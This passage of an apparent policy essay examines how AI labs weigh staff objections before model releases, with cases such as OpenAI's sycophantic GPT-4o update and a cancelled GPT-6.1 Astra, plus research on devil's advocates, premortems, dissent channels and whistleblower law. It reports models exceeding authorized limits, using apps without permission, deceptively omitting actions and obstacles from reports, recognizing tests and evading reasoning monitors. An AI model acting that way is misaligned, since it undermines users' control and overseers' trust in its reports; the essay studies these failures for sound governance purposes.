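Before the launch, nobody knew whether the testers' unease meant anything, though it's easy to side with them now. Experienced testers may well find something slightly off in many harmless updates. Suppose that 50 of every 1,000 updates have a serious fault in how the model behaves, and that testers feel uneasy about 40 of those 50 and about 285 of the 950 sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a 40 in 325 chance of a serious fault, or about 12%. That is more than double the 5% for updates overall, but if a lab dropped every update that made testers uneasy, most of the ones it dropped would be sound.

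The A/B test should have changed that estimate very little. Users tend to like a model that agrees with them, so a sycophantic update would probably do well on a test of what users like. Suppose 36 of the 40 faulty updates pass the A/B test, along with 228 of the 285 sound ones. Among the updates that made the testers uneasy and then passed, 36 in 264 are faulty, or about 14%. In this invented example, passing the test slightly raises the chance that an update is faulty. OpenAI treated the users' approval as a reason to set aside the testers' concern, but the fault could just as well have caused that approval.

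A 14% chance would have justified spending a few more days finding out what the testers had noticed. A simple test would have been to give the model the same business plan many times, half the time from a user who loves it and half from a user who doubts it, and count how often its verdict follows the user's. The lab could have built this test at the time, especially since sycophancy was already under discussion.

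### The rollback and the promise

OpenAI started releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. Staff watched the reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night they reduced much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. They began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults.

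The response took only days, which supports the argument that labs can review hosted models more lightly because they can withdraw them. But a concern existed before the launch, and nobody acted on it until the update had reached ChatGPT's general users. Restoring the old model also couldn't help a person who had already quit a job or sent an angry message on the updated model's advice.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its experts' hands-on checks, and sometimes let volunteers try an update early and give direct feedback. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. Its most important promise was to consider blocking a launch over problems with deception, reliability or personality, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good.

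Under that rule, the testers' unease could have stopped the April update. But the testers still have no veto, because someone else decides whether their unease is serious enough. The rule also sets no minimum for blocking a release, such as two experts with the same complaint, so OpenAI could overrule its testers again without breaking the rule.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's researchers had firmer evidence when they objected to GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and two smaller GPT-6 models later that month, a pace Gangwar (2026) calls "breakneck" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*. The new model was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It was supposed to do more complex tasks with less human help, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling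 behaviour in safety tests* (2026).

On September 28 the Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal tests, and the company confirmed it the same day. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the limits users had authorized and whether it reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*). Jain also described high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Gangwar adds that the model had used apps without permission.

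These two faults are worse together. If an agent deletes a folder it was told to leave alone, the user can restore it when the agent reports the deletion, but may not notice until the backup has expired if the agent leaves it out of its report.

Jain also said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press story in Japan Today. A more persistent agent finishes more tasks, but it's also more likely to get around obstacles that people put there on purpose. On a test that counted only finished tasks, the extra persistence would probably have looked like pure progress. User ratings had similarly rewarded the behaviour that turned out to be the problem in the GPT-4o update.

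This time, OpenAI could measure the problem, in part with its test based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-6 Astra had never gone beyond its permitted target in that test, and OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model. OpenAI had also reported that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Because GPT-6 Astra had done well, at least on OpenAI's own tests, the researchers could point to a decline in GPT-6.1 Astra instead of arguing from a few bad examples.

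The Associated Press quoted Jain but didn't identify who made the final decision. Under OpenAI's published framework, the chief executive or a delegate would have made it, with advice from safety staff. The agency described the release as delayed, while other outlets called it cancelled. OpenAI's next Astra release was a different version, GPT-6.2, so "cancelled" turned out to be more accurate.

Circumstances helped the researchers. The week before, OpenAI had paused the training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorization. Sam Altman was already calling for the industry to slow down. AI executives were due at the White House the day after the announcement, and it would have been awkward to arrive just after approving a model that exceeded its authority more often than the previous one. OpenAI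 also had a model less than four weeks old to sell in the meantime, whereas Google had no chatbot on the market when its reviewers objected to Bard.

OpenAI gave up a chance to present the model at its annual developer conference, where companies like to show new models. It confirmed the decision the day before the conference, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) notes. A company that cared only about publicity could have said nothing and released the model a few weeks late. But the case doesn't show that the same test results would have stopped a launch in a quieter month, or a launch that OpenAI needed more.

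The decision applied to only one model in the 6.1 series. On October 26 OpenAI published a safety report on a sibling model, GPT-6.1 Terra, titled *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The report has separate sections on whether the model respects warnings, avoids deceiving users and resists a planted opportunity to cheat.

### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November. The system card is dated November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the card's main findings, which compare the new model with GPT-6 Astra instead of the cancelled model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* adds results from simulated workplace tasks.

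| Compared with GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|
| Better | Took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks; has stronger protection against rivals who want to train their own models on its answers |
| About the same | Most alignment tests, especially those in which the model works as an agent |
| Worse | More often left known obstacles out of its reports; showed more signs of recognizing that it was being tested; was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning |
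| Worse, then partly corrected | Resistance to jailbreaks, after which OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses |

The model was also more capable, which makes the same lapse more serious. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was the first model OpenAI had released to reach High in AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

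GPT-6.2 Astra seems to have avoided one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, since it took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6.1 Astra had also done worse than its predecessor at honestly reporting its actions, and GPT-6.2 Astra did worse at honestly reporting obstacles. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a test called "Blocker Deception". A blocker is something that prevents the work from getting done, such as a missing file. If a user asks for an analysis of twelve monthly sales reports and the model can find only eleven, an honest answer mentions the missing report. Otherwise, the user may assume the total covers the whole year.

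OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions, and released the model. This may have been reasonable, because leaving out an obstacle is often less serious than hiding an unauthorized action, and the omissions increased in only two tests. But the instructions may not protect people who use the model through other products.

The two decisions also show that OpenAI may release a model despite a worse score. Somebody decided that one decline in honest reporting was too large and that another was acceptable. "Worse than its predecessor" could mean that a model misreports its work in 2% of tasks instead of 1%, or in 30% instead of 1%. OpenAI could make these decisions easier to check by setting a limit before the tests, such as allowing no model to conceal an action in more than 1% of tasks, and by publishing the results for models it cancels.

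Another weakness of comparing a model with its predecessor is that the predecessor may not have been very good. Mowshowitz thought GPT-6 Astra was already "pretty misaligned". He also expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, so he reads similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. If a lab lets each new model be slightly worse than the last in one respect, it could also end up far below its original standard without ever approving a large decline.

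### Objectors with and without a veto

| | Who objected | Their evidence | Whether they could block it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bard | Two reviewers and many staff testers | Examples of false and dangerous answers | No | Google's executives approved a limited launch |
| GPT-4 test in India | Some OpenAI staff, once the test had begun | A missing approval and reports of strange behaviour | The safety board's approval was required, but Microsoft didn't wait for it | Microsoft ran the test and later launched more widely |
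| GPT-4o update | Some expert testers | A feeling that the model was slightly off | No | OpenAI launched the update and withdrew it within days |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's researchers | Worse results than the previous model on two tests | No, under OpenAI's published framework | OpenAI cancelled the release |

Giving the objectors a veto would probably have changed only one of the four decisions. If Google's two reviewers had had one, Bard would have launched later or in a different form. The safety board was the only body whose approval was required, but Microsoft went around it before it could use that power, and could have skipped a second approval just as easily. The people who tested the GPT-4o update thought it was only slightly off, and few employees would block a launch over that. The researchers who examined GPT-6.1 Astra were the only objectors who got their way, and they persuaded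 the company without a veto.

A right to be heard helps only if leaders are willing to listen, and OpenAI's leaders may have been unusually willing in September 2026. A veto matters most when objectors have good evidence and leaders don't want to hear it. The release of Bard may have been such a case, though the evidence was weaker than it could have been.

### Concerns that nobody has measured

In these three cases, objections backed by stronger evidence had more effect on the release. A feeling that something was off didn't stop the GPT-4o update. Google's testers had concrete examples, which seem to have helped limit the launch. OpenAI's researchers had test results and a previous model to compare them with, and they stopped the release. The cases also differ in company, year and commercial pressure, so the quality of the evidence may not have decided the outcomes. Still, an executive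 can overrule a vague concern much more easily than a drop in test scores.

Objectors can sometimes turn weak evidence into strong evidence quickly. In a couple of days, a few of Google's testers could have asked both Bard and ChatGPT the same 200 questions about dangerous activities. If Bard had given 30 dangerous answers and ChatGPT 10, the gap would have been too large to attribute to chance, and the executives would have had to explain why they accepted it. When an objection is vague, a lab could routinely give the objector some help and a short time to try to measure the problem before anyone decides.

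Ignoring concerns that an objector can't measure would be risky, because labs tend to build a test for a fault after it has caused trouble. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy after the GPT-4o update, and a test for exceeding permitted targets after the Hugging Face incident. When a new kind of fault first appears, there is usually no test for it, and an experienced tester's unease may be the only warning.

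Test results may also be getting less reliable. If GPT-6.2 Astra can often tell that it is being tested, its good scores are weaker evidence of how it behaves with customers. Mowshowitz expects later Astra models to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes its approach. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did badly on tests, but a later model with the same faults might recognize those tests and pass them. OpenAI would then again have good test results and a few uneasy experts, which is the situation its 2025 promise was meant for. The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show whether OpenAI would keep that promise.

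## Required dissent and protected channels for objecting

To avoid depending on an uneasy tester to speak up, a lab can require someone to argue against each release, or it can give people who already have doubts a safe way to reach someone with power. Psychologists have tested the first option in experiments. The best evidence on the second comes from government agencies, some of which have run formal dissent channels for decades.

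### Giving somebody the job of objecting

A devil's advocate is a group member whose job is to argue against the plan the group favours. In dialectical inquiry, a related method, the critic must also offer a rival plan. In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared both methods with consensus, in which members talk until they agree. Groups that used either method made better recommendations and worked from better assumptions than the consensus groups. Members of the consensus groups, though, were happier with their group and accepted its decision more readily.

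Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, got similar results with middle managers who worked on strategic planning. Managers in the conflict groups made better decisions and questioned their own assumptions more, but again accepted the outcome less. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time, and a lab that releases several models a year would get plenty of practice.

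One explanation is that a critic stops a group from wasting its members' abilities. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989) found in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* that groups with built-in conflict made significantly better recommendations than their average member had made alone, while consensus groups did not.

The method also seems to help with hidden profiles, where a group can find the right answer only by pooling what each member knows. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but had more personal friction. It also warns that the benefit may shrink when the right answer is harder to find.

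Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies from fifty years of research on structured conflict. The experiments favour devil's advocates, while the case studies inside organizations support dialectical inquiry. Most of the experiments used students, and Fjermestad notes that the experiments left out leadership. This is a serious omission for a lab, where the critic would be arguing in front of a chief executive who may already have promised customers a launch.

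### When the critic doesn't mean it

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubted that people take objections seriously when they know the critic is playing a part. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-hand account of two experiments on this.

In the first, four people sat at a table with partitions between them and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All of them favoured less than $150,000. The researchers had scripted the messages that each participant received from the others. In these scripts, two of the others always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, sincerely argued for a high award, or argued for one because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used exactly the same arguments.

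Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced sincere dissent had the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate came up with more arguments for the view they already held. If a release meeting works the same way, routinely assigning someone to argue against release could leave the product team more confident in its view.

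In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested whether it helps if the devil's advocate believes the argument. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and afterwards each participant listed as many solutions as possible. Some participants didn't know the devil's advocate's real opinion, some knew she disagreed with her argument, and some knew she agreed with it. None of these versions made a significant difference to the solutions. Only sincere dissent led to more solutions, and more creative ones.

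A lab that wants to appoint a critic might not solve the problem by choosing somebody with real doubts. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate who believed her own case differed only in that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play the role, and that request alone seems to have made her dissent less effective.

However, Nemeth measured thoughts and ideas, while Schweiger and his co-workers measured the quality of decisions. An assigned critic can be better than none but still worse than a sincere one. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three, also found that real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their favourite option.

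Real disagreement and a devil's advocate can also work together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups decide repeatedly how to divide money between two options, to study escalation, the tendency to keep backing a losing choice. Escalation fell in groups whose members really disagreed and which also used a devil's advocate. A lab that has spent months preparing a launch faces a similar temptation to carry on.

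Business Standard's *Creating contrarian teams*, an extract from a book on group decisions, does not strongly endorse devil's advocates, because the evidence is mixed. But it describes a narrower duty that should help in theory: to disclose what one knows even if it contradicts the apparent consensus. For a lab, this duty looks more promising than a duty to argue. If a reviewer has to report that a safeguard failed twice last week, the others can check the logs, so the reviewer's sincerity doesn't matter.

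### When reviewers really disagree

The best experiment on sincere disagreement, reported in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), had students choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad ones, while each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student knew all four good points and only two of the bad ones for each weaker candidate, and only three good points and all three bad ones for the best.

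Students first chose a candidate alone. The researchers then grouped the students in threes based on those choices, which let the researchers control who disagreed with whom. Some other groups had all the facts from the start.

| Members' first choices | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All the same, and wrong | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Different, but all wrong | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Different, and one of them right | 26 of 42 (62%) |
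| Every member had all the facts | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped groups even when every member was wrong. Groups that disagreed talked for about 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71% of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54% for groups that agreed. Members of one unanimous group told each other their choice and hired that candidate without mentioning any facts. Groups with one dissenter succeeded as often as groups whose three members all wanted different candidates, so a single dissenter may be enough.

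The rise from 7% to 26% is barely statistically significant, but the further rise to 62% is much more solid. The study appears to conflict with Stasser and Titus's original experiment, in which disagreement didn't help, but the two experiments used different methods. Stasser and Titus tried to create disagreement by handing out different facts, which controlled people's preferences only loosely, while Schulz-Hardt and colleagues asked people what they preferred before forming the groups.

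Suppose ten people at a lab are qualified to review a model and two of them have doubts about it. If the lab picks three of the ten at random, there is a 47% chance that it picks neither doubter. The lab could instead ask all ten for a private first opinion and include at least one doubter in the review. This takes almost no effort, and the doubter's objections are sincere. The review meeting should still begin with facts, since groups do worse when members start by announcing their preferences.

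De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that the benefits of disagreement break down quickly as conflict becomes more intense. For example, someone who has fought the same executive over the last four releases may have little influence on the fifth, even if their objection is right.

### Imagining that the release has failed

In a premortem, everyone on the team looks for flaws in a plan, so no one person has to be the critic. The leader tells the team to imagine that the plan has failed spectacularly, and each member writes down every reason they can think of. They then take turns reading out one reason at a time, starting with the project manager. Afterward, the project manager uses the full list to strengthen the plan. The psychologist Gary Klein popularized the method in 2007.

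Collins argues in *The premortem* that the research on premortems is thin. Advocates often cite a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, in which people gave about 30% more reasons for an event when they imagined that it had definitely happened than when they imagined that it might happen. Klein described this as a 30% improvement in people's ability to identify reasons correctly, but Collins points out that the study didn't assess whether the reasons were good.

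In 2010 Veinott and colleagues tested the premortem by having 178 students evaluate a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. The premortem reduced their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing its pros and cons, or only its cons. Confidence also rose the most in the premortem group after the students thought of solutions. A team at a lab that has listed twenty possible failures and a fix for each may therefore feel safer than it should.

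Gallop and Bischoff's 2016 experiment is closer to a release review. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to find risks and suggest changes, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. Premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible. They were also better at spotting the rare, severe problems that had surprised planners in the real project the exercise was based on.

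*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports less encouraging results. In three studies and a pilot, with 2,345 people in total, participants predicted basketball and fantasy football results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining failure reduced their overconfidence, but they tended to blame the failure on bad luck and other things outside their control, and they were no more likely to act to improve their results. Participants worked alone, so the findings may not apply to teams.

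An AI lab's list could easily have the same bias. A product team may write that a clever attacker found a new jailbreak, and leave out that the team skipped the fine-tuning tests because they were slow. The leader could correct for this by asking each person for at least one cause that the lab could have prevented, and by assigning someone to check the most serious causes by a deadline. With those additions, an hour's premortem before each major release seems well worth the time. It is the only form of required dissent discussed here that experienced engineers have tested on a technical plan, although one good experiment is limited evidence.

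### Dissent channels at two government agencies

A dissent channel gives employees another way to object if they were not in the meeting or were overruled there. The US State Department opened its Dissent Channel in 1971, when many diplomats were angry about the Vietnam War. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has a procedure for "differing professional opinions."

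| | State Department | NRC |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The department's American employees, but not contractors | Employees and contractors |
| What they can object to | Important questions of foreign policy | An established position on a matter within the agency's mission |
| Who must reply | The Policy Planning Staff, normally within 30 to 60 working days | The head of the office or region, after a panel of three has reviewed the objection |
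| Appeal | None | To the agency's top career manager or, for some offices, its chairman |
| Usual number | A handful of messages a year | A few cases a year |

The State Department forbids retaliation against people who use its Dissent Channel and promises that senior officials will see their messages. The best-known messages have rarely changed policy. In 2016, 51 diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government, but President Obama didn't order them. In 2017, about a thousand people signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary responded that they should accept the policy or leave, and a rule against retaliation does little to reassure people after a statement like that.

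The message that looks best in hindsight came from the embassy in Kabul. On July 13, 2021, 23 staff members warned that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and urged the State Department to speed up evacuations. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message and replied. The next day, the government announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had worked with the US, but it must have been planning them already. Kabul fell on August 15. The warning was accurate and reached Blinken about a month before that, but it isn't clear that it changed much.

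The NRC's procedure is better designed for technical disputes. The objector proposes one of the three panel members, so at least one reviewer is likely to give the objection a fair hearing. The panel writes a report, and the agency can publish the file if the objector agrees.

The procedure is slow, however. In July 2013 Michael Peck, formerly the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, argued that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument and, in September 2014, his appeal. Fourteen months may be acceptable for a plant that will run for decades, but OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after finding that it had reached the Critical level. On the NRC's schedule, a decision on an objection to such a release would come after the lab had released several more models.

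A second NRC procedure, called non-concurrence, suits a release decision better because the decider sees objections before making the decision. An employee who is supposed to sign off on a document can refuse and write down why. Managers have to respond, and the objection goes with the document to the person who gives final approval. The procedure also doesn't require anyone to play devil's advocate, because people who agree can sign.

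### Challenger, Columbia and NASA's rules

NASA changed its rules on dissent after losing two space shuttles, each with seven people aboard. On the night before Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold could stop rubber seals in the boosters from working. They recommended against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature of the coldest earlier launch. NASA managers challenged the recommendation. Thiokol's managers then discussed it privately, and one told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. They reversed the recommendation. A seal failed the next morning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff.

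The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the officials who made the final decision to launch hadn't known about the engineers' objection. Managers below them had treated it as settled. A dissent channel can't work if middle managers can close an objection before it reaches the people making the final decision.

The space shuttle Columbia was lost in February 2003 when its wing, which a piece of foam had hit during launch, failed on re-entry. Engineers had made three separate requests for photographs of the wing in orbit to assess the damage, but managers turned them down or let them drop. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote but did not send an email warning of grave danger and reminding his colleagues of the safety posters that urged staff to speak up.

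The investigators found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. The engineers couldn't prove the danger without the photographs that managers had refused to order. Staff at a lab could face the same problem. Objections backed by measurements have had more effect on releases than vague unease, but a tester needs time and computing power to measure anything. A right to object should therefore include the right to run a quick test.

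Under NASA's current rules, a team member who disagrees with a decision can go along with it or file a formal dissent. The two sides then jointly write down which facts they agree on and where they differ, and the next level of management decides. The objector can appeal all the way to NASA's administrator. NASA also gave its engineering and safety chiefs a line of authority and funding separate from the projects they review, so a project manager can't punish them by cutting their budget.

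The rules had an early test in June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery because foam might again break off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged, and that a delay would only add pressure to later flights. The two officials recorded their objections on the document certifying that the shuttle was ready, but didn't try to stop the launch because the crew could shelter on the station. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

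One safe flight doesn't prove that Griffin was right about the foam. But unlike the officials who launched Challenger, he knew who objected and why, and he gave his reasons in public. In February 2009, NASA delayed another Discovery flight after an all-day review because participants weren't satisfied with the evidence about a valve that had cracked on the previous mission. The shuttle launched in March after more tests. Too few such cases are known to show how often dissent succeeds at NASA, but these show that objections can reach top officials before they decide to launch.

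### What staff at AI labs can report

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names. A few weeks earlier, reporters had revealed that under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose their shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it dropped the terms.

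The letter asked AI companies to stop using such agreements to block criticism about risks, and to encourage open criticism. It also called for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. Its most contested demand was that companies not retaliate against staff who publicly share confidential information about risks after other routes have failed. Without some such right, employees have nowhere to take their concerns once the internal routes fail, though a company could reasonably worry about its secrets.

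Anthropic's policy now meets some of these demands. As of July 2026, staff can report possible breaches anonymously or by name, and they have more than one choice of recipient, including an executive who doesn't report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report concerns that officer, they can send it to a member of the board. The company promises to investigate promptly, protect the person from retaliation and tell the board every quarter about all such reports, including those it found baseless. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that discourage people from raising safety concerns in public.

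This channel is for breaches of the policy, so an employee who thinks a release follows every rule but is still a mistake has nothing to report. For disagreements of that kind, Anthropic collects internal criticism of each Risk Report. The criticism goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer before they approve the report, and to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. At least 200 employees see the final report without redactions, so many people could notice an omission.

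The main weakness is timing, because Risk Reports come out every three to six months instead of with each model. A tester who has doubts about a model in September might find that the next round of criticism begins after the model has launched. The directors and trustees also usually learn of the criticism after the executives have decided. However, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals' models already pose similar risks.

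OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. Staff can use an anonymous hotline or go to their managers, the legal department or human resources. The policy forbids retaliation and leaves staff free to contact regulators. OpenAI's governance framework lists employee warnings among the ways the company may detect a safety incident, but sets out no procedure for staff who disagree with a planned release. The framework doesn't require anyone to answer an employee who thinks the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation is wrong.

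### Protection in law

Company policies can change, and employees may doubt that a company will enforce a promise against itself. California and the European Union now have legal protections for AI developers' staff. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced an AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Proposed US act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors and former staff | Employees and contractors |
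| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Breaches of federal law, security weaknesses and serious dangers to the public |
| Where they can report it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company who can investigate | The company, national authorities, or the EU's AI Office through an encrypted tool | Federal authorities, Congress, or people in the company who can investigate |
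| Status in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Tool open since November 2025; protection for reports on the AI Act since August 2026 | Still a proposal |

SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Each month they must update anyone who has made a report, and each quarter they must share the reports with their officers and directors. The law strongly protects the employees it covers. If a company punishes one of them and the employee shows that a protected report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

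SB 53's protections cover few people and few subjects. An engineer on the product team who comes across a problem by accident may not count as responsible for safety risks. A catastrophic risk has to involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The experts who thought the GPT-4o update felt slightly off would have had nothing to report under the law. Nobody outside the companies and the government knows how much staff use it, since the attorney general's first annual summary isn't due until 2027.

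Grassley's bill would extend protection to contractors and to employees in every state. Someone who lost their job for reporting a danger could get it back, with double the lost pay. Workers couldn't sign these rights away in a contract. The bill would matter most to people who have few protections now, such as a contractor in Texas who tests models for a California lab.

None of these measures makes a lab wait for an answer before it releases a model. The European Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, but only after its own investigation. The laws protect people who report serious wrongdoing, but most arguments about a release are between people who are following the rules and interpret the evidence differently.

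### A written minority opinion with every release

A lab could handle ordinary disagreement by requiring a written case against every release, which the chief executive would have to read and answer before approving the model. The best argument for this rule is that it protects timid reviewers. Leadership can't easily blame a member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group for writing down the objections to one model if the member has to do so for every model.

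The main danger is that the duty to dissent becomes a ritual. According to Nemeth, the Catholic Church appointed a devil's advocate to argue against proposed saints from 1587 until 1983. When it later considered Mother Teresa, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, one of her fiercest critics, to make the case against her. He clearly meant what he said, though the Church decided that his argument was irrelevant.

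An objection is less informative when the reviewer has to object to every model. Suppose 1% of models have a serious fault, and a reviewer who is free to stay silent objects to 30% of the faulty models and 10% of the sound ones. When this reviewer objects, the chance of a serious fault rises from 1% to about 3%. If the reviewer has to object every time, the chance stays at 1%. The executive then has to judge from the text alone whether the objection matters, and may start skimming after reading many that didn't.

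A lab could keep most of the protection of required dissent, and lose less of the information, by requiring every reviewer to report findings but not to object. Each reviewer would have to report the worst thing they found, the most important test they couldn't run, and their own estimate of the chance of a serious fault. Only those who really opposed the release would write a minority opinion. A timid reviewer would still have to disclose a failed safeguard, and a minority opinion would still mean that somebody was worried.

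The lab should also check whether the procedure is working. If none of the last thirty minority opinions led to a test, a new safeguard or a reply longer than a sentence, the procedure is a formality. If nobody has written a minority opinion in two years, the reviewers may all agree, or they may have stopped trying. An anonymous survey could help the lab find out which.

### A right to reach the board

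Another proposal would let any employee take an objection directly to the board. Transluce's staff already have a similar right at OpenAI, where they can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee. Employees arguably need this right more than Transluce's staff do, because they have more to lose if an executive resents the objection.

The State Department employs tens of thousands of people and usually gets a handful of dissent messages a year, which suggests that a lab's board would not receive as many complaints as executives may fear. Underuse seems the more likely problem, since people will keep quiet if they expect objecting to change nothing and do some damage to their careers.

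Giving every employee the right to delay a release would be unworkable, at least without someone to screen the objections. Suppose 300 employees know enough about a model to object to it, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound one. If they judged independently and any objection automatically delayed the launch, about 95% of sound models would be released late.

A right to an answer would burden the lab much less. The lab could promise a written reply before release to any objection sent to the board at least three working days before the planned date, with one named director reading both the objection and the reply. The director, but not the employee, could ask the committee for a delay. NASA's practice of having both sides write down what they agree on would save the director time. The arrangement depends on staff learning about a launch early enough to object, which many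 at OpenAI didn't in November 2022.

### Objections as evidence in court

Company lawyers may dislike all of this because, if a model causes harm, a court could order the lab to hand over its records. The injured people's lawyers could then use as evidence a memo in which the lab's own biologist had predicted the harm. Executives who fear this may ask people to raise concerns by phone rather than in writing, and reviewers who worry that the press will quote them may soften their objections.

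In 2023 a House committee demanded a copy of the Kabul message and threatened to hold Secretary of State Blinken in contempt of Congress. The committee had a good reason to want the message, because it was evidence of what the government had known. Blinken resisted, arguing that diplomats would stop using the dissent channel if they expected politicians to read their messages. The State Department eventually let committee members see the message with the names removed.

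A lab could send every objection through its lawyers and try to keep it confidential as legal advice. But in the US, that protection covers communications made to get legal advice, and people can still be questioned about the underlying facts. Sending objections through lawyers would also let them control who reads each one, which could recreate the problem NASA had with Challenger.

Keeping no formal record of objections wouldn't reduce a lab's legal risk much, since staff who can't object formally will still message each other about their concerns. Journalists obtained Google's internal messages about Bard, and OpenAI's former directors had to testify about ChatGPT under oath. Alarmed messages with no reply look worse in court than a clear objection with a careful answer. The legal risk is greatest for a lab that overrules serious objections and can't explain why.

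Some confidentiality is still reasonable. The board could get the full minority opinion with names attached. The public could get a short version in the system card, for example that two of nine reviewers advised waiting for another test of the model's behaviour on long tasks. Readers would learn that the reviewers disagreed but not who dissented, so those two reviewers would have less reason to keep future doubts to themselves.

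## What waiting costs when rivals do not wait

A chief executive may read a written objection and agree that a model needs another month of tests. The executive can still argue that a rival will release a similar model next week, so the lab would lose customers by waiting and no one would be safer. Anthropic and OpenAI have both included versions of this argument in their safety frameworks.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause

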